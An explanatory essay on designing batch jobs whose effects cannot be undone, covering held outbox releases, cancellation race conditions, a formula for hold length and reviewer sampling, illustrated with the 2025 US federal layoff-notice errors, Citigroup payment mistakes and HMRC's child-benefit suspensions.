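| Monday 17:00 | The job checks the employees' private e-mail addresses with an outside service | 1,000 names and addresses, in a file labelled "dismissal notices" | The service's copy |
| Monday 17:30 | The job marks the personnel records | Nothing | Nothing |
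| Monday 18:00 | The job closes the accounts | An automatic alert to each employee's private phone | 1,000 alerts and a night without access |
| Monday 23:00 | A separate program exports personnel records to the pension fund | The records, including the new marks | The fund's copy and anything the fund has done with it |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The relay sends the official notices | Nothing, because the agency has stopped it | Nothing |

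The agency has prevented every official notice, but information about all 1,000 employees has already reached someone outside.

The address check requires the agency to send the employees' names to the service, in a file whose label reveals why it is asking. A designer is likely to overlook this disclosure because the check changes no records. If only software handles the file and a contract requires the service to delete it within an hour, the agency may be able to restore everything that matters to the employees. If the service keeps the file and its staff can read it, the agency has disclosed 400 false dismissals before changing any records.

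A query can disclose names even if nothing in it labels what they are for. If an authority asks a pension fund for the early-retirement entitlements of 1,000 particular people, the fund will have a good idea of what the authority is planning.

Many account systems automatically alert users when their accounts close, as a precaution against intruders. A designer who searches the job's own code for outgoing e-mail will not find this alert, because the account system sends it. The alert does not mention dismissal, but an employee who receives it and then cannot log in may well suspect she has been dismissed. If she calls a few colleagues and they have received the same alert, she can be fairly sure that it was not a technical fault.

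Suppressing the alert would only partly help. The employee would still notice when she tried to log in, and anyone who e-mailed her might receive an automatic reply saying that her address no longer exists.

**The nightly export**, which another team may have written years earlier, copies whatever is in the personnel records at 23:00, including marks that the agency will remove nine hours later. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping other processes away from a changed value until the change is confirmed or undone. If the export replaces the fund's whole file every night, Tuesday's export will correct the data, but if it sends only new entries, somebody has to send a correction. In either case, the fund's software may already have e-mailed the employees about their pension options at 07:00 on Tuesday, two hours before the agency planned to tell them anything.

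For many of the 400, the point of no return was probably the alert at 18:00 on Monday, 15 hours before the official notice. For an employee whose phone was switched off until the agency had reopened her account, it may have been the fund's e-mail. If neither message reached her in time, all that remains is to find out who has seen her name.

### Rearranging the job

None of these early effects passes through the outbox, so discarding its rows cannot stop them. To find them, a designer has to look beyond the job's own code, list the programs that read or react to each record the job changes, and consider what each query reveals to whoever answers it. The agency can also run the job on a few invented employees, using phone numbers and mailboxes it controls, and see what arrives. This test will miss any disclosure that produces no message, such as the copy at the address service.

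With this information, the agency can apply the ordering rule to all the effects:

1. The job checks the selection using only the agency's own data.
2. It copies any file that a later step will delete.
3. It records the proposed dismissals in a separate table that the nightly export does not read.
4. It calculates the final pay and writes the notices, payments and list of names to the outbox.
5. A person with the authority to do so approves the dismissals.
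6. The relay releases the notices.
7. The job marks the personnel records and closes the accounts, and the relay releases the payments and the list.

The agency can reverse steps 1 to 5 by itself, provided that the outbox releases nothing before the approval. The later steps are mostly retriable, and the agency can post a letter if an e-mail address does not work. The job may therefore contain no pivot in the strict sense used by Zhang and colleagues. For each employee, the point of no return is now the release of her notice.

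If an agency sends the notices before it closes accounts, an angry employee could delete files. To reduce this risk, it can close each account at the moment it releases that employee's notice, or make the account read-only. If it insists on closing the accounts first, it has to treat the closure as the first notice and complete all its checks before then.

Like an ordinary outbox, a saga would keep sending the notices even if the decision was wrong. If the agency discovers the mistake after 50 notices have gone out, the operator should stop the relay and leave the job half finished. The agency then has only 50 notices to check and perhaps correct, because the other 950 employees have received nothing.

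## How long should an effect be held before release?

An operator can stop the relay after 50 notices only if someone discovers the mistake while the relay is still sending, and sending may take only seconds. A hold, which is a deliberate delay between commit and release, gives the agency more time to find the mistake. It also delays every correct notice and payment, so a longer hold is not always better.

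### From held to delivered

An ordinary outbox needs two additions to support a hold. Each row gets an earliest release time, and the relay ignores the row until then. The status column, which so far contained only "pending" or "sent", gets four values:

| Status | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The notice exists only in the agency's own database | Cancelled or released |
| Cancelled | A person or an automatic check has withdrawn the notice | Nothing |
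| Released | The relay is sending the notice, and nobody can cancel it any more | Delivered |
| Delivered | The receiving system has confirmed that it has the notice | Nothing |

The relay marks a row "released" just before it sends the notice, so that nobody can cancel a message already on its way. After a crash, it resends every row still marked "released", so duplicates remain possible, as with an ordinary outbox.

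Staff need to know what each status means, because other systems use similar words differently. On GOV.UK Notify, the UK government's messaging service, "sent" means only that the service has passed a letter to a printing company, according to *Message status*. The company prints letters at 5:30 p.m. and dispatches them on the next working day.

The agency should keep cancelled rows instead of deleting them. A restored backup can return a cancelled row to "held", just as it can return a sent one to "pending", so the separate send log should record cancellations too.

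### A cancellation at the last moment

Suppose the hold on a dismissal notice ends at 10:00, and a clerk tries to cancel the notice at almost the same moment:

1. The relay reads the row and finds that it is held and that its release time has come.
2. The clerk's program reads the row and also finds that it is held.
3. The clerk's program changes the status to "cancelled" and confirms this to the clerk.
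4. The relay, relying on what it read in step 1, e-mails the notice.

The employee now has a dismissal notice that the agency's records list as cancelled. Nobody will send her a correction, because the clerk believes she never received the notice.

The error is possible because each program checks the status in one step and acts on it in another. Combining the two steps in a single database command prevents it. The relay's command changes the row to "released" only if it is still "held", and the clerk's command changes it to "cancelled" under the same condition. Each program then checks how many rows its command changed. If it changed one, the program has claimed the row, and if it changed none, the other program claimed it first.

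The *Transaction Isolation* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual explains why only one of two transactions can succeed when each tries to update the same row on the condition that it is still "held". The later transaction waits until the earlier one commits or aborts. If the earlier one commits, Postgres by default checks the later command's condition again on the updated row. The row is no longer "held", so the command changes nothing. Under stricter settings, the later transaction gets an error and has to start again, and it then finds that the row has changed.

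The relay must commit the new status before it sends the notice. If it sent the notice first and its transaction then aborted, the database would let the waiting cancellation go ahead, and the clerk would again see a cancellation confirmed for a notice that had already been sent.

When the clerk cancels a batch while the relay is working through it, some rows will be cancelled and others released. Her program should list both groups, since the employees whose rows were released need a correction.

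### Checking the decision again at release

Facts can change during a hold. An employee on the dismissal list may resign or win an appeal, and a claimant who is losing her benefit over a missing document may send it in. The longer the hold lasts, the more likely it is that a decision that was right when the program made it will be wrong when the relay carries it out.

ASAP.gov, a US federal payment system, checks scheduled payments against current conditions. According to its help page *Modify Payment Request Schedule*, a requester can date a payment up to 32 days ahead if the agency permits it. ASAP.gov rejects the payment and notifies the requester online if the amount exceeds the available balance, or if the account is closed or the recipient deactivated before the settlement date.

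An agency can do something similar by storing the version number of the personnel record in the outbox row. Before the relay releases the notice, it locks the record and compares its current version number with the stored one. If they differ, the relay leaves the notice on hold and alerts a caseworker. It should not rewrite the notice itself, because a reviewer may have approved the earlier wording. If the caseworker changes the decision, she cancels the row and creates a new one with its own hold. The check cannot detect an appeal that hasn't been entered in the system, so staff have to enter incoming letters before the hold ends.

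*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype that rechecks the actions of AI agents. When a person approves a held action, the prototype resubmits it from the beginning, because the agent's permissions may have changed. This confirms that the agent still has permission to perform the action, but not that the action is still correct. The prototype can also have a time limit, after which it rejects the action if no one has responded.

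Most holds release the effect unless somebody objects. A dismissal notice should be sent only if somebody approves it, since an employee loses little if her notice arrives late. Pension payments that thousands of people depend on should usually go out unless somebody objects, because one absent official could otherwise stop everyone's income.

### "Undo send" and future-dated payments

The "undo" button in an e-mail program is a very short hold. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail cannot recall a sent message and instead delays sending it for a few seconds. The default is five seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, but users can choose 10, 20 or 30. The new version of Outlook allows up to ten seconds. In the classic version, users can create a rule that keeps every message in the Outbox for up to 120 minutes, and can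 define exceptions to it.

Transports Québec, the province's transport ministry, has a mailing service that automatically delays every immediate mailing by five minutes so that staff can cancel it if they notice a mistake. A hold of this length gives senders time to stop errors they recognise right after clicking, such as a wrong address or a missing attachment. It would hardly help if a program had wrongly selected 400 names, since comparing them with the personnel files would take someone longer than five minutes.

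Payments often wait much longer. Bacs, the clearing system used to pay nearly 90% of UK employees, takes three working days to complete a payment. According to *Bacs System Principles* (2026), the payer submits a file on day 1, the banks process it on day 2, and the money reaches recipients' accounts on day 3. Bacs also accepts files up to 30 calendar days before the processing date.

Autopay Online Plus' *Committing a payment file*, the instructions for a service that submits such files, describes a sequence of states much like that of a held outbox row. Its "Committed" has nothing to do with a database commit:

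| Status | When it begins | What the payer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | An authorised user confirms the file with a code | Withdraw the file herself |
| Locked | At the next hourly sweep | Ask the service to extract the file |
| Sent | 15 minutes after the sweep | Ask for extraction before 17:00 that day |

The sweeps continue until 22:00. If the 17:00 deadline applies to all of them, a payer whose file leaves at 18:15 has already missed it.

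Deadlines also vary between institutions that use the same clearing system. Unity Trust Bank's *Bacs Direct Submission* lets the payer recall or amend a payment until 3 p.m. on day 2, the processing day. *How to recall a BACS payment*, a manual for UK tax-credit staff, requires the request to arrive by 11 a.m. on the day before the payment is due. An agency should plan around the earliest deadline that applies to it and count working days. For example, a payment due on Tuesday, 26 May 2026, after a bank holiday, was processed the previous Friday. Under Unity Trust Bank's rule, a payer who discovered an error on Saturday was too late to recall the payment, three days before it was due.

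Once the agency sends a future-dated payment file, it relies on the bank to honor a cancellation, and the bank has already seen the names and amounts. Holding the file in the agency's own outbox avoids both problems, so it is better for the agency to finish its checks before sending the file and keep the bank's cancellation deadline as a backup.

### Calculating the length

The best length depends largely on how quickly somebody would notice a mistake. Let p be the probability that a batch is wrong, L the loss if a wrong batch goes out, and c the cost of delaying the batch by one hour. Suppose that someone would notice a mistake at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that detection takes 1/λ hours on average. The probability that a mistake is still undetected after h hours is then e^(−λh), and the expected cost of a hold of h hours is:

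c·h + p·L·e^(−λh)

Here c·h is the cost of waiting, and p·L·e^(−λh) is the expected loss from a mistake that nobody catches in time.

Making the hold slightly longer costs c per additional hour and reduces the expected loss by p·L·λ·e^(−λh) per hour. This saving shrinks as the hold continues, because somebody would probably have found any mistake by then. The hold should end when the saving has fallen to c. Solving p·L·λ·e^(−λh) = c for h gives:

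h = ln(pLλ/c)/λ

This applies if pLλ is greater than c. Otherwise even the first minute of waiting costs more than it saves, so the best hold is zero.

Suppose one in 100 batches of the dismissal notices is wrong (p = 0.01), a wrong batch causes a loss of $5 million, detection takes 12 hours on average (λ = 1/12), and delay costs $500 an hour. At the start of the hold, waiting reduces the expected loss by about $4,167 an hour, which is 8.33 times the hourly cost of delay. The natural logarithm of 8.33 is 2.12, and multiplying it by 12 hours gives a hold of about 25 hours.

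| Hold | Cost of waiting | Expected loss from undetected mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 12 hours | $6,000 | $18,400 | $24,400 |
| 24 hours | $12,000 | $6,800 | $18,800 |
| 25.4 hours | $12,700 | $6,000 | $18,700 |
| 48 hours | $24,000 | $900 | $24,900 |
| 72 hours | $36,000 | $100 | $36,100 |

The best hold reduces the expected cost from $50,000 to about $18,700. It still lets 12% of wrong batches through, because catching more of them would cost more than it saved. A 24-hour hold costs only about $45 more than the best hold, so the agency could wait a day instead.

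Software engineers have used the same mathematics to decide how long to test a program before releasing it. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates a rule that Goel and Okumoto published in 1981. The rule balances the cost of further testing against the extra cost of repairing a fault after release, and it has the same logarithm and cut-off at zero. Goel and Okumoto also add a cost of late delivery to the hourly cost of testing. But their model assumes that people test the program throughout the delay, whereas an outbox row can wait for 25 hours without anyone looking at it.

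An agency will rarely know these figures precisely, but errors in L have a fairly small effect because the best hold depends on the logarithm of L. If a wrong batch cost $10 million instead of $5 million, the best hold would be only about eight hours longer. An error in p can matter more if it brings the result close to the cut-off. If only one batch in 1,000 were wrong and the other figures were unchanged, the best hold would be zero.

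Detection speed matters most in practice. If a good reviewer cut the average detection time from 12 hours to two, the best hold would fall to about eight hours and the expected cost to about $4,900. Better review would therefore save the agency money if it cost less than an extra $13,800 per batch. If detection took more than 100 hours on average, the formula would give a best hold of zero.

The assumption of a constant detection rate fails at night and on weekends. A 25-hour hold that begins on Friday evening ends on Saturday evening, before any office worker has seen the batch. The agency should set the release time so that the hold includes enough working hours, although this also makes people wait through the weekend for their notices.

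### Someone has to look at the held batch

In the dismissal example, each of the 400 employees would recognise the mistake at once, but only after receiving the notice. If nobody else would notice it during the hold, λ is zero and the expected cost is c·h + p·L, so each hour of waiting adds to the cost without preventing any harm. A hold is useful only if someone who can recognise the error examines the batch before release.

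This also makes past incidents a poor guide to λ. If an agency's mistakes usually came to light within a day, but recipients reported most of them, that figure describes detection after release. The agency should count only the mistakes that its own staff or software found.

Some mistakes may be impossible for any reviewer to detect, for example because the personnel file itself is wrong. If a reviewer can discover only half of all wrong batches and the other figures stay the same, the best hold is about 17 hours and the expected cost is about $39,600. Of that, $25,000 comes from mistakes that waiting would never reveal, so better source data would help more here than a longer hold.

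Experiments with people who supervise AI agents suggest that a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to shorten a hold. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how well people check an agent's work from a record of its steps. Participants missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A list of dismissals is easier to read than a computer program, so these results may not fully apply to it.

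The amount of material a reviewer has to check also matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways review becomes a formality. People come to trust automated results and stop forming their own view of the task, and repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex. An official who has to approve 1,000 names one after another is likely to do both.

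A better approach is to give the reviewer a few specific tasks. She can compare the size of the batch with earlier ones, since 1,000 dismissals in an agency that normally dismisses 20 people a month would be suspicious even before she read any names. She can also check a random sample against the original files. If 400 of the 1,000 dismissals are wrong and she recognises every wrong one she sees, a sample of ten will miss the problem less than 1% of the time. If only four are wrong, a sample of ten will miss them all about 96% of the time, and a sample of 200 will still do so about 41% of the time. Sampling can therefore reveal a faulty selection rule, but it is a poor way to find a few individual errors. To catch those, the agency can ask each employee's supervisor to confirm that the employee belongs on the list.

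The reviewer should not be the person who prepared the batch, because that person is likely to repeat the same misunderstanding. The U.S. Treasury's federal payment system applies this principle by strictly separating the people who create a payment schedule from those who certify it.

For less serious messages, an agency can also release a small random part of the batch, wait for recipients to report errors, and then release the rest. An error in an information letter would do little harm to the first 50 recipients, but if the letters were dismissals, about 20 of those 50 people would receive a false notice, which is too much harm to accept for a test.

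### People who are waiting

A hold protects people from wrong decisions, but it also delays correct ones. Since most batches are correct, most of the people who wait gain nothing from the delay, and some are harmed by it. A claimant with no savings may miss a rent payment because a benefit arrives a day late, and a flood warning is useless if it arrives after the flood.

This is a good argument against one fixed delay for everything. The formula can take account of it, provided that c includes the losses of the people who are waiting as well as the agency's own costs. An agency that counted only its own costs would hold benefits for too long, because the delay costs it almost nothing. The following figures are again invented:

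| Effect | Expected loss without a hold (p·L) | Average detection time | Cost of delay per hour | Best hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning | $2,000 | 1 hour | $100,000 | None |
| Emergency benefit payments | $5,000 | 4 hours | $1,000 | 54 minutes |
| Monthly newsletter | $100 | 30 minutes | $20 | 69 minutes |
| Dismissal notices | $50,000 | 12 hours | $500 | 25 hours |

Putting a price on a missed rent payment is uncomfortable, and reasonable people will choose different amounts. The cost of a delay also jumps at deadlines instead of rising evenly by the hour. If rent is due on the 1st, a delay from the 28th to the 29th may do no harm, while a delay from the 1st to the 2nd could cause a late fee. An agency should therefore set a latest release time for each effect in addition to the calculated hold length. Some laws also require a waiting period, which the calculation cannot shorten.

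Regular payments can often be held without delaying anyone. If the office calculates the June benefits five days before they are due, it can hold them for most of that time, until the file has to be sent, and still pay on time. But more facts can change in five days than in one, which makes the check at release more important.

The office can also release part of a batch. If a reviewer doubts 30 of 5,000 payments, she can keep holding those and release the other 4,970. This needs no special procedure because each payment has its own row in the outbox.

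Some payments are urgent even in a category that normally waits, such as a payment to a family that has just lost its home. Caseworkers need a way to release these payments early, but if it is too easy, they will use it whenever a hold is inconvenient. The system should therefore require a named person to enter a reason, and should store the exception in the same transaction that makes the release time earlier. The automated job should not be able to grant itself an exception. An urgent payment should still go through the automatic check for changed facts, which takes only milliseconds.

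A supervisor should read the recorded exceptions regularly. If caseworkers release a large share of one kind of payment early and rarely make mistakes, the hold for that kind is probably too long. If the same few people account for most of the exceptions, they may be avoiding review.

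## What happens after a notice or a payment has gone out by mistake?

Once the relay has released an effect, the agency can only compensate for it. How well that works depends mainly on who controls the place where the effect arrived. If the agency wrote to its own staff or moved money between its own accounts, it can often reverse the step itself. If the message or money has reached a stranger, the agency has to ask for help, and the stranger may refuse.

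### Recalling an e-mail

When one organisation e-mails another, its mail server sends the message to the recipient's server, which replies with the code 250 once it has accepted the message. Under the internet standard for this exchange, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the receiving server is then responsible for delivering the message or reporting a failure. The standard has no command for recalling a message.

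When the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation, the same administrators usually run both mailboxes, so they can remove a message after delivery. The original recall function in Microsoft's Outlook did this indirectly, by sending a second message that caused the recipient's copy of Outlook to delete the first if it was still unread. The newer version removes the message directly from mailboxes on Microsoft's hosted mail service. According to Microsoft's documentation, it removes messages even if they have been read, unless an administrator has restricted it to unread ones. Neither version can recall a message from a recipient outside the organisation.

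| Where the message is | What the sender can do |
|---|---|
| In the agency's outbox | Cancel it |
| In a colleague's mailbox, unread | Remove it, often without her noticing |
| In a colleague's mailbox, read | Remove the copy, if the settings allow it |
| On another organisation's server | Send a correction |

Recalling a message does not remove photographs of it or copies forwarded to a private address. Recalling it without explanation can also leave the recipient worse off. An employee who read a dismissal notice at night and finds it gone in the morning does not know whether she still has a job, and she has lost her only written evidence. The agency should therefore send a correction whenever it recalls a message that someone may have seen.

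### The layoff notices of 10 October 2025

Late on Friday, 10 October 2025, during a US government shutdown, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) e-mailed layoff notices to more than 1,000 people, many of them at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). MSNBC (2025) reported that by the following evening many of the recipients had received a second e-mail withdrawing the first, with the word "Recession" in its subject line, apparently a misspelling of "rescission".

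An anonymous HHS official told MSNBC that around half of the layoffs were mistakes and blamed a "miscoding error". The manager of the response to that year's measles outbreak and the manager's deputy both received notices, and HHS soon moved to reinstate them.

HHS needed ten days to establish how many notices it had sent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Shutdown-Related Reductions in Force* (2025), which came out of a lawsuit by federal employees' unions, lists the figures that HHS and other officials gave the court:

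| Date of the statement | Number of notices |
|---|---|
| 10 October | 1,100 to 1,200 sent |
| 14 October | About 1,760 sent, although HHS had intended to send 982 |
| 20 October | 954 still in force |

HHS attributed the difference to "data discrepancies and processing errors". It withdrew about 800 notices, or 46% of those it had sent, which is close to the official's "around half". Neither HHS nor the official said that software had chosen the employees, so the case is not evidence about automated selection.

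If HHS knew on Friday that it wanted to lay off 982 people, checking the batch size against that number might have caught the error. The first count is also worrying because it was at least 560 too low. A complete send log could have prevented that mistake.

Other notices had smaller errors. The Census Bureau sent six of its 108 notices to people who had already left. One HHS employee, whose division was not due for layoffs, received a notice naming a division that was. Such a recipient cannot tell whether the agency chose the wrong person or only printed the wrong division.

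HHS had sent the notices to work accounts, so it might have been able to recall them. But CDC employees had already compiled a shared list of who had received one, and MSNBC had seen it. A recall could have removed the unread copies, but it would have been too late to keep the layoffs secret.

Notices could also harm employees who had not read them. Across the government, some employees did not know their notice period had started, because they could not open their work e-mail during the shutdown or had instructions not to. Those who had read their notices had trouble getting answers, because the personnel staff who would normally help were on leave or had lost their own jobs. According to a statement the court cited, personnel staff at the CDC came back for a weekend to work on the notices and then had to issue notices to themselves.

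### Reversing 3,605 layoffs

On 12 November 2025 the president signed a funding law that ended the shutdown and cancelled the layoffs that agencies had carried out since 1 October. The law gave each agency five days to send affected employees a letter stating their reinstatement date and the amount of any back pay. Federal News Network counted 3,605 layoff notices in the agencies' filings, ranging from more than 1,300 at the tax authority to 54 at the cybersecurity agency, and reported that the agencies had withdrawn them. Other counts are higher. Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'* gives roughly 4,200.

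The reversal could be this thorough because US law requires a delay between the notice and the dismissal. An agency normally has to give 60 days' notice, and never less than 30. With the full 60 days, a notice sent on 10 October would have ended the recipient's employment on about 9 December, four weeks after Congress acted. The court had also stopped the agencies from carrying out many of the layoffs. The agencies could not take back the news, but most of the recipients had not yet lost their jobs.

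The US Small Business Administration gave 73 employees 30 days' notice on 29 September and dismissed them when the period ended on 29 October. On 17 November it told them by letter that it was withdrawing the layoffs. The next day a second letter said their dismissals "remain in effect", without explaining why. The government's position was that the new law did not cover notices given before the shutdown.

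The court disagreed. Its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force* (2025), dated 17 December, required the agencies in the case to reinstate everyone they had dismissed between 1 October and 12 November, with full back pay. The government appealed but dropped the appeal on 2 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Lawyers Drop Appeal in Legal Battle Over Shutdown Layoffs* (2026).

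A correction is also an external effect, and the Small Business Administration's letters show that it needs as much checking as the original notice. If the agency had settled its reading of the law before writing, the employees would not have regained and lost their jobs within a day. Agencies should also keep the exact text of each correction. The State Department told the court it had notified employees that it had rescinded their separation. It later admitted that the e-mail had said only that their leave continued.

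### Was the lawsuit moot?

After agencies had withdrawn the 3,605 notices, the government argued that the unions' lawsuit was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. This was reasonable for the employees who had their jobs back, but the December order showed that the agencies had not reinstated everyone. The guidance that had led to the notices also remained in place after they were withdrawn, so another shutdown could have produced more of them.

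The case continued until September 2026, when the unions and the Justice Department agreed to settle. *Unions, Feds Settle Suit Over Gov't Shutdown Layoffs* (Smith, 2026) reported the agreement on the 25th. Agencies must remove permission for layoffs from their shutdown plans, according to *Unions Win Withdrawal of Shutdown Mass Firing Orders* (2026), a press release from SEIU, one of the unions. An agency that wants to restore that permission must give 30 days' notice. The two offices behind the guidance had 30 days to tell agencies that it no longer applied, according to Common Dreams. They had withdrawn it by early November, according to a retirees' group cited in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal agencies withdraw 2025 guidance on shutdown layoffs of federal workers* (2026).

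The settlement does little about the distress the first notices caused. Its main benefit is that the unions would have a month to object before an agency could plan layoffs for another shutdown. In 2025 they had to ask a court to stop layoffs already under way.

### Finding the dismissed employees

To correct a dismissal, an agency has to reach the person it dismissed. In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, dismissed a group of employees on a Thursday and tried to bring many of them back the next day. The Associated Press reported that up to 350 were dismissed, while the Energy Department said fewer than 50. NBC News reported that the agency struggled to contact the dismissed employees because they had lost access to their government e-mail. Managers had to ask the remaining staff for their former colleagues' private contact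 details.

Closing the accounts made the mistake harder to correct. An agency can avoid this by first saving each employee's private address and phone number in a list that can be used without those accounts. It should also give employees a number to call and be ready to answer, because someone who receives a dismissal and then a retraction within two days may reasonably suspect that the retraction is a fraud.

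### Employees who had moved on

The longer a reversal takes, the more likely people are to have made other plans. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the part of the CDC that studies workplace hazards, put many of its staff on leave in April and May 2025. In January 2026, "a couple hundred" of them in Cincinnati received an e-mail ordering them back to work the next morning, according to their union. WVXU's *NIOSH workers put on leave by Trump administration* reported that some had retired or taken other jobs by then and had to decide whether to return. Restoring their old positions did not allow NIOSH to make them give up new jobs.

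Some people leave after a layoff notice even if they are paid throughout. In March 2025 the Education Department sent layoff notices to 299 of the 575 employees of its Office for Civil Rights, which investigates discrimination in schools. Courts blocked the dismissals, and the department kept the employees on paid leave but did not let them work. By December, 52 had left, or about one in six, according to NPR's *Education Department recalls fired attorneys amid civil rights complaint backlog* (2025). The department then told an unknown number of the other 247 to report for work on 15 December, but said it would continue to defend the layoffs in court.

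These were deliberate policies, unlike the mistaken CDC notices, and the department still wanted to carry them out. They show what a reversal costs after months instead of a day. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, estimated that the department spent between $28 million and $38 million on employees who were not allowed to work. Klein (2026), in *Ed. Dept. Paid Civil Rights Staffers Up to $38 Million*, explains that GAO could give only a range because the department had not produced the cost records that the administration required.

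Meanwhile, the office had far fewer people to handle complaints. Between March and September 2025 it received more than 9,000 and resolved 7,072, 90% of them by dismissal, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department paid laid-off OCR staff $38M while dismissing most complaints*. A source inside the department told NPR that about 25,000 complaints were pending in December, but the department did not confirm the figure.

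### The price of rebuilding a research office

In December 2026 GAO published a report on the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research and statistics office. The institute had 192 employees in January 2025 and 22 a year later. Of the 170 who left, 106 lost their jobs in a single round of layoffs in March 2025. The institute also ended 108 contracts from February 2025 onwards. Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says* gives these amounts:

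| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated savings on salaries and benefits | $33 million |
| Estimated cost of severance, paid leave and other separation expenses | $19 million |
| Money withdrawn from the 108 contracts | More than $136 million |
| Money later committed again to 32 of those contracts | More than $83 million |

The first two lines show that the layoffs reduced spending on staff by $14 million, but this excludes the cost of recruiting new people and of work that nobody did. The institute rehired seven of the people it had laid off after paying them a combined $300,000 in severance, or about $43,000 each, according to Education Week's *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (2026). It also hired at least nine statisticians and research analysts and advertised more positions.

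It is less clear how many of the contracts the institute revived. Education Week reports that roughly a third were reinstated, which matches the 32 contracts in the table. Higher Ed Dive notes that some of the $83 million may instead have compensated contractors whose work did not resume, in which case the institute paid to end those contracts and got no further research. The department gave GAO no estimate of its overall savings or losses on the contracts.

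One of the contracts supported an annual report on American education that the law requires by 1 June. The 2025 edition appeared in May 2026, 11 months late and shorter than usual. Another contract provided the experts who review grant proposals, and without it the institute had difficulty running new grant competitions. Reviving a contract can restart the work, but researchers who needed the statistics or grants in 2025 have already gone without them.

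The department told Education Week that GAO had ignored its successes, and that hiring for specialised skills was "disciplined, agile management" and no sign that the restructuring had failed. A few new hires do not prove that all the cuts were wrong, but the department kept so little documentation that its claim is hard to test. When laid-off employees' cases reached a federal court, the only record from the time of the decision was a one-page organisation chart with the affected people marked in red. Selectively reversing the layoffs is also difficult because nobody can look up why the department chose a particular person.

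An agency can hire again after layoffs without getting its former staff back. The Education Department's student-loan office went from 1,440 employees to 731 and then set out to add around 380, according to NPR's *The U.S. Education Department fired thousands of workers* (2026). A spokeswoman said that none of the new employees were former staff returning to their old jobs. The employees' union replied that the jobs had hardly changed. The hiring did not undo the harm to the people who had lost those jobs, and the office had to train their replacements.

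### Two errors at Citigroup

How easily a mistaken payment can be recovered depends on where the money has gone, even though money seems easier to return than a job because dollars are interchangeable. Two mistakes at the American bank Citigroup show the difference. The Financial Times reported the first in February 2025, and the second led to a long lawsuit in New York.

| | Customer credit, April 2024 | Revlon payment, August 2020 |
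|---|---|---|
| Intended amount | $280 | About $7.8 million in interest |
| Actual amount | $81 trillion | Nearly $900 million |
| Staff who handled or checked it without noticing | Two | Three |
| Discovery | About 90 minutes after the entry | The next day |
| Location of the money | Citigroup's own books | Accounts of outside lenders |
| Outcome | The bank reversed the entry within hours | The bank won on appeal after two years |

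The $81 trillion that Citigroup credited by mistake was only an entry in the bank's own accounts. Once a third employee noticed it, the bank could reverse it without asking anyone, and no money left the bank. Citigroup said that other controls would have stopped a payment of that size anyway. A smaller error might have been more dangerous, because a mistaken credit of $28,000 would have attracted less attention and the customer might have withdrawn it before anyone noticed.

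Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pass on an interest payment to the lenders. Its software required staff to enter the payment as though Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then direct the principal to an internal account so that only the interest would go out. Staff had to change three settings to do this but changed only one, so the bank also sent the lenders the principal, using its own money.

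Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. They argued that Revlon owed them the money, although most of it was not due until 2023. A trial judge ruled in their favour in February 2021, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022.

The lenders all received the same kind of payment through the same mistake, so the mistake does not explain why some returned the money and others refused. Each had to decide whether it was entitled to the payment and whether it was worth fighting for. Once a payment has reached another bank, the sender usually needs the recipient's consent or a court order to get it back. Even with a court order, the sender may recover very little if the recipient has gone bankrupt.

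Public authorities can sometimes recover an overpayment without the recipient's consent. A benefits office, for example, can often deduct the excess from a claimant's later payments. But if she has already spent the money on rent, the deduction leaves her short in the following months because of the office's mistake.

### A payment that stops by mistake

An authority can also cause harm by failing to send a payment. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country and not returned. Thousands of these families still lived in the UK. The Guardian and other news organisations reported in the autumn that the records often lacked a return journey. A family from Northern Ireland, for example, might fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, where UK border systems did not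 record their return.

HMRC asked the families to prove that they still lived in the UK. In an earlier trial, it had compared the travel records with tax records, which can show that a parent is still working in the country. It dropped this check when it expanded the scheme. After the errors became public, HMRC apologised, restored the check and promised to give families time to respond before stopping their payments.

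An underpayment is easier to correct than an overpayment in one respect, because the authority can restart the benefit and pay the arrears without anyone having to return money. But the family has to manage without the money until then. Child benefit for an eldest child was £26.05 a week in 2025, so a missed four-week payment came to £104.20. A household without savings might have to borrow or miss a bill.

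A hold on outgoing payments does not catch a benefit that a program has stopped by mistake, because the stopped payment never appears in the outbox. A reviewer who looks only at the waiting rows sees nothing wrong. She has to compare the list with the previous one and check the people who are missing. She also needs information from a second source, because checking the same travel records again would only confirm the mistake.

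The hold should apply to the decision to stop paying. The authority can write to the family first, continue paying for a month, and stop only if the reply, or the lack of one, supports the suspicion that the family has moved abroad. If it has moved, the month's delay puts about £104 at risk for one child, which the authority may be able to recover. If the family is still in the country, the delay prevents the harm, and the family is well placed to notice the mistake.

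### What back pay does not repair

The law that ended the 2025 shutdown required agencies to return laid-off employees to their status of 30 September "without interruption" and to pay them what they would otherwise have earned. Legally, this is close to restoring a backup, because the employment record continues as if the layoff had never happened, although the employees still lived through the weeks before they were reinstated.

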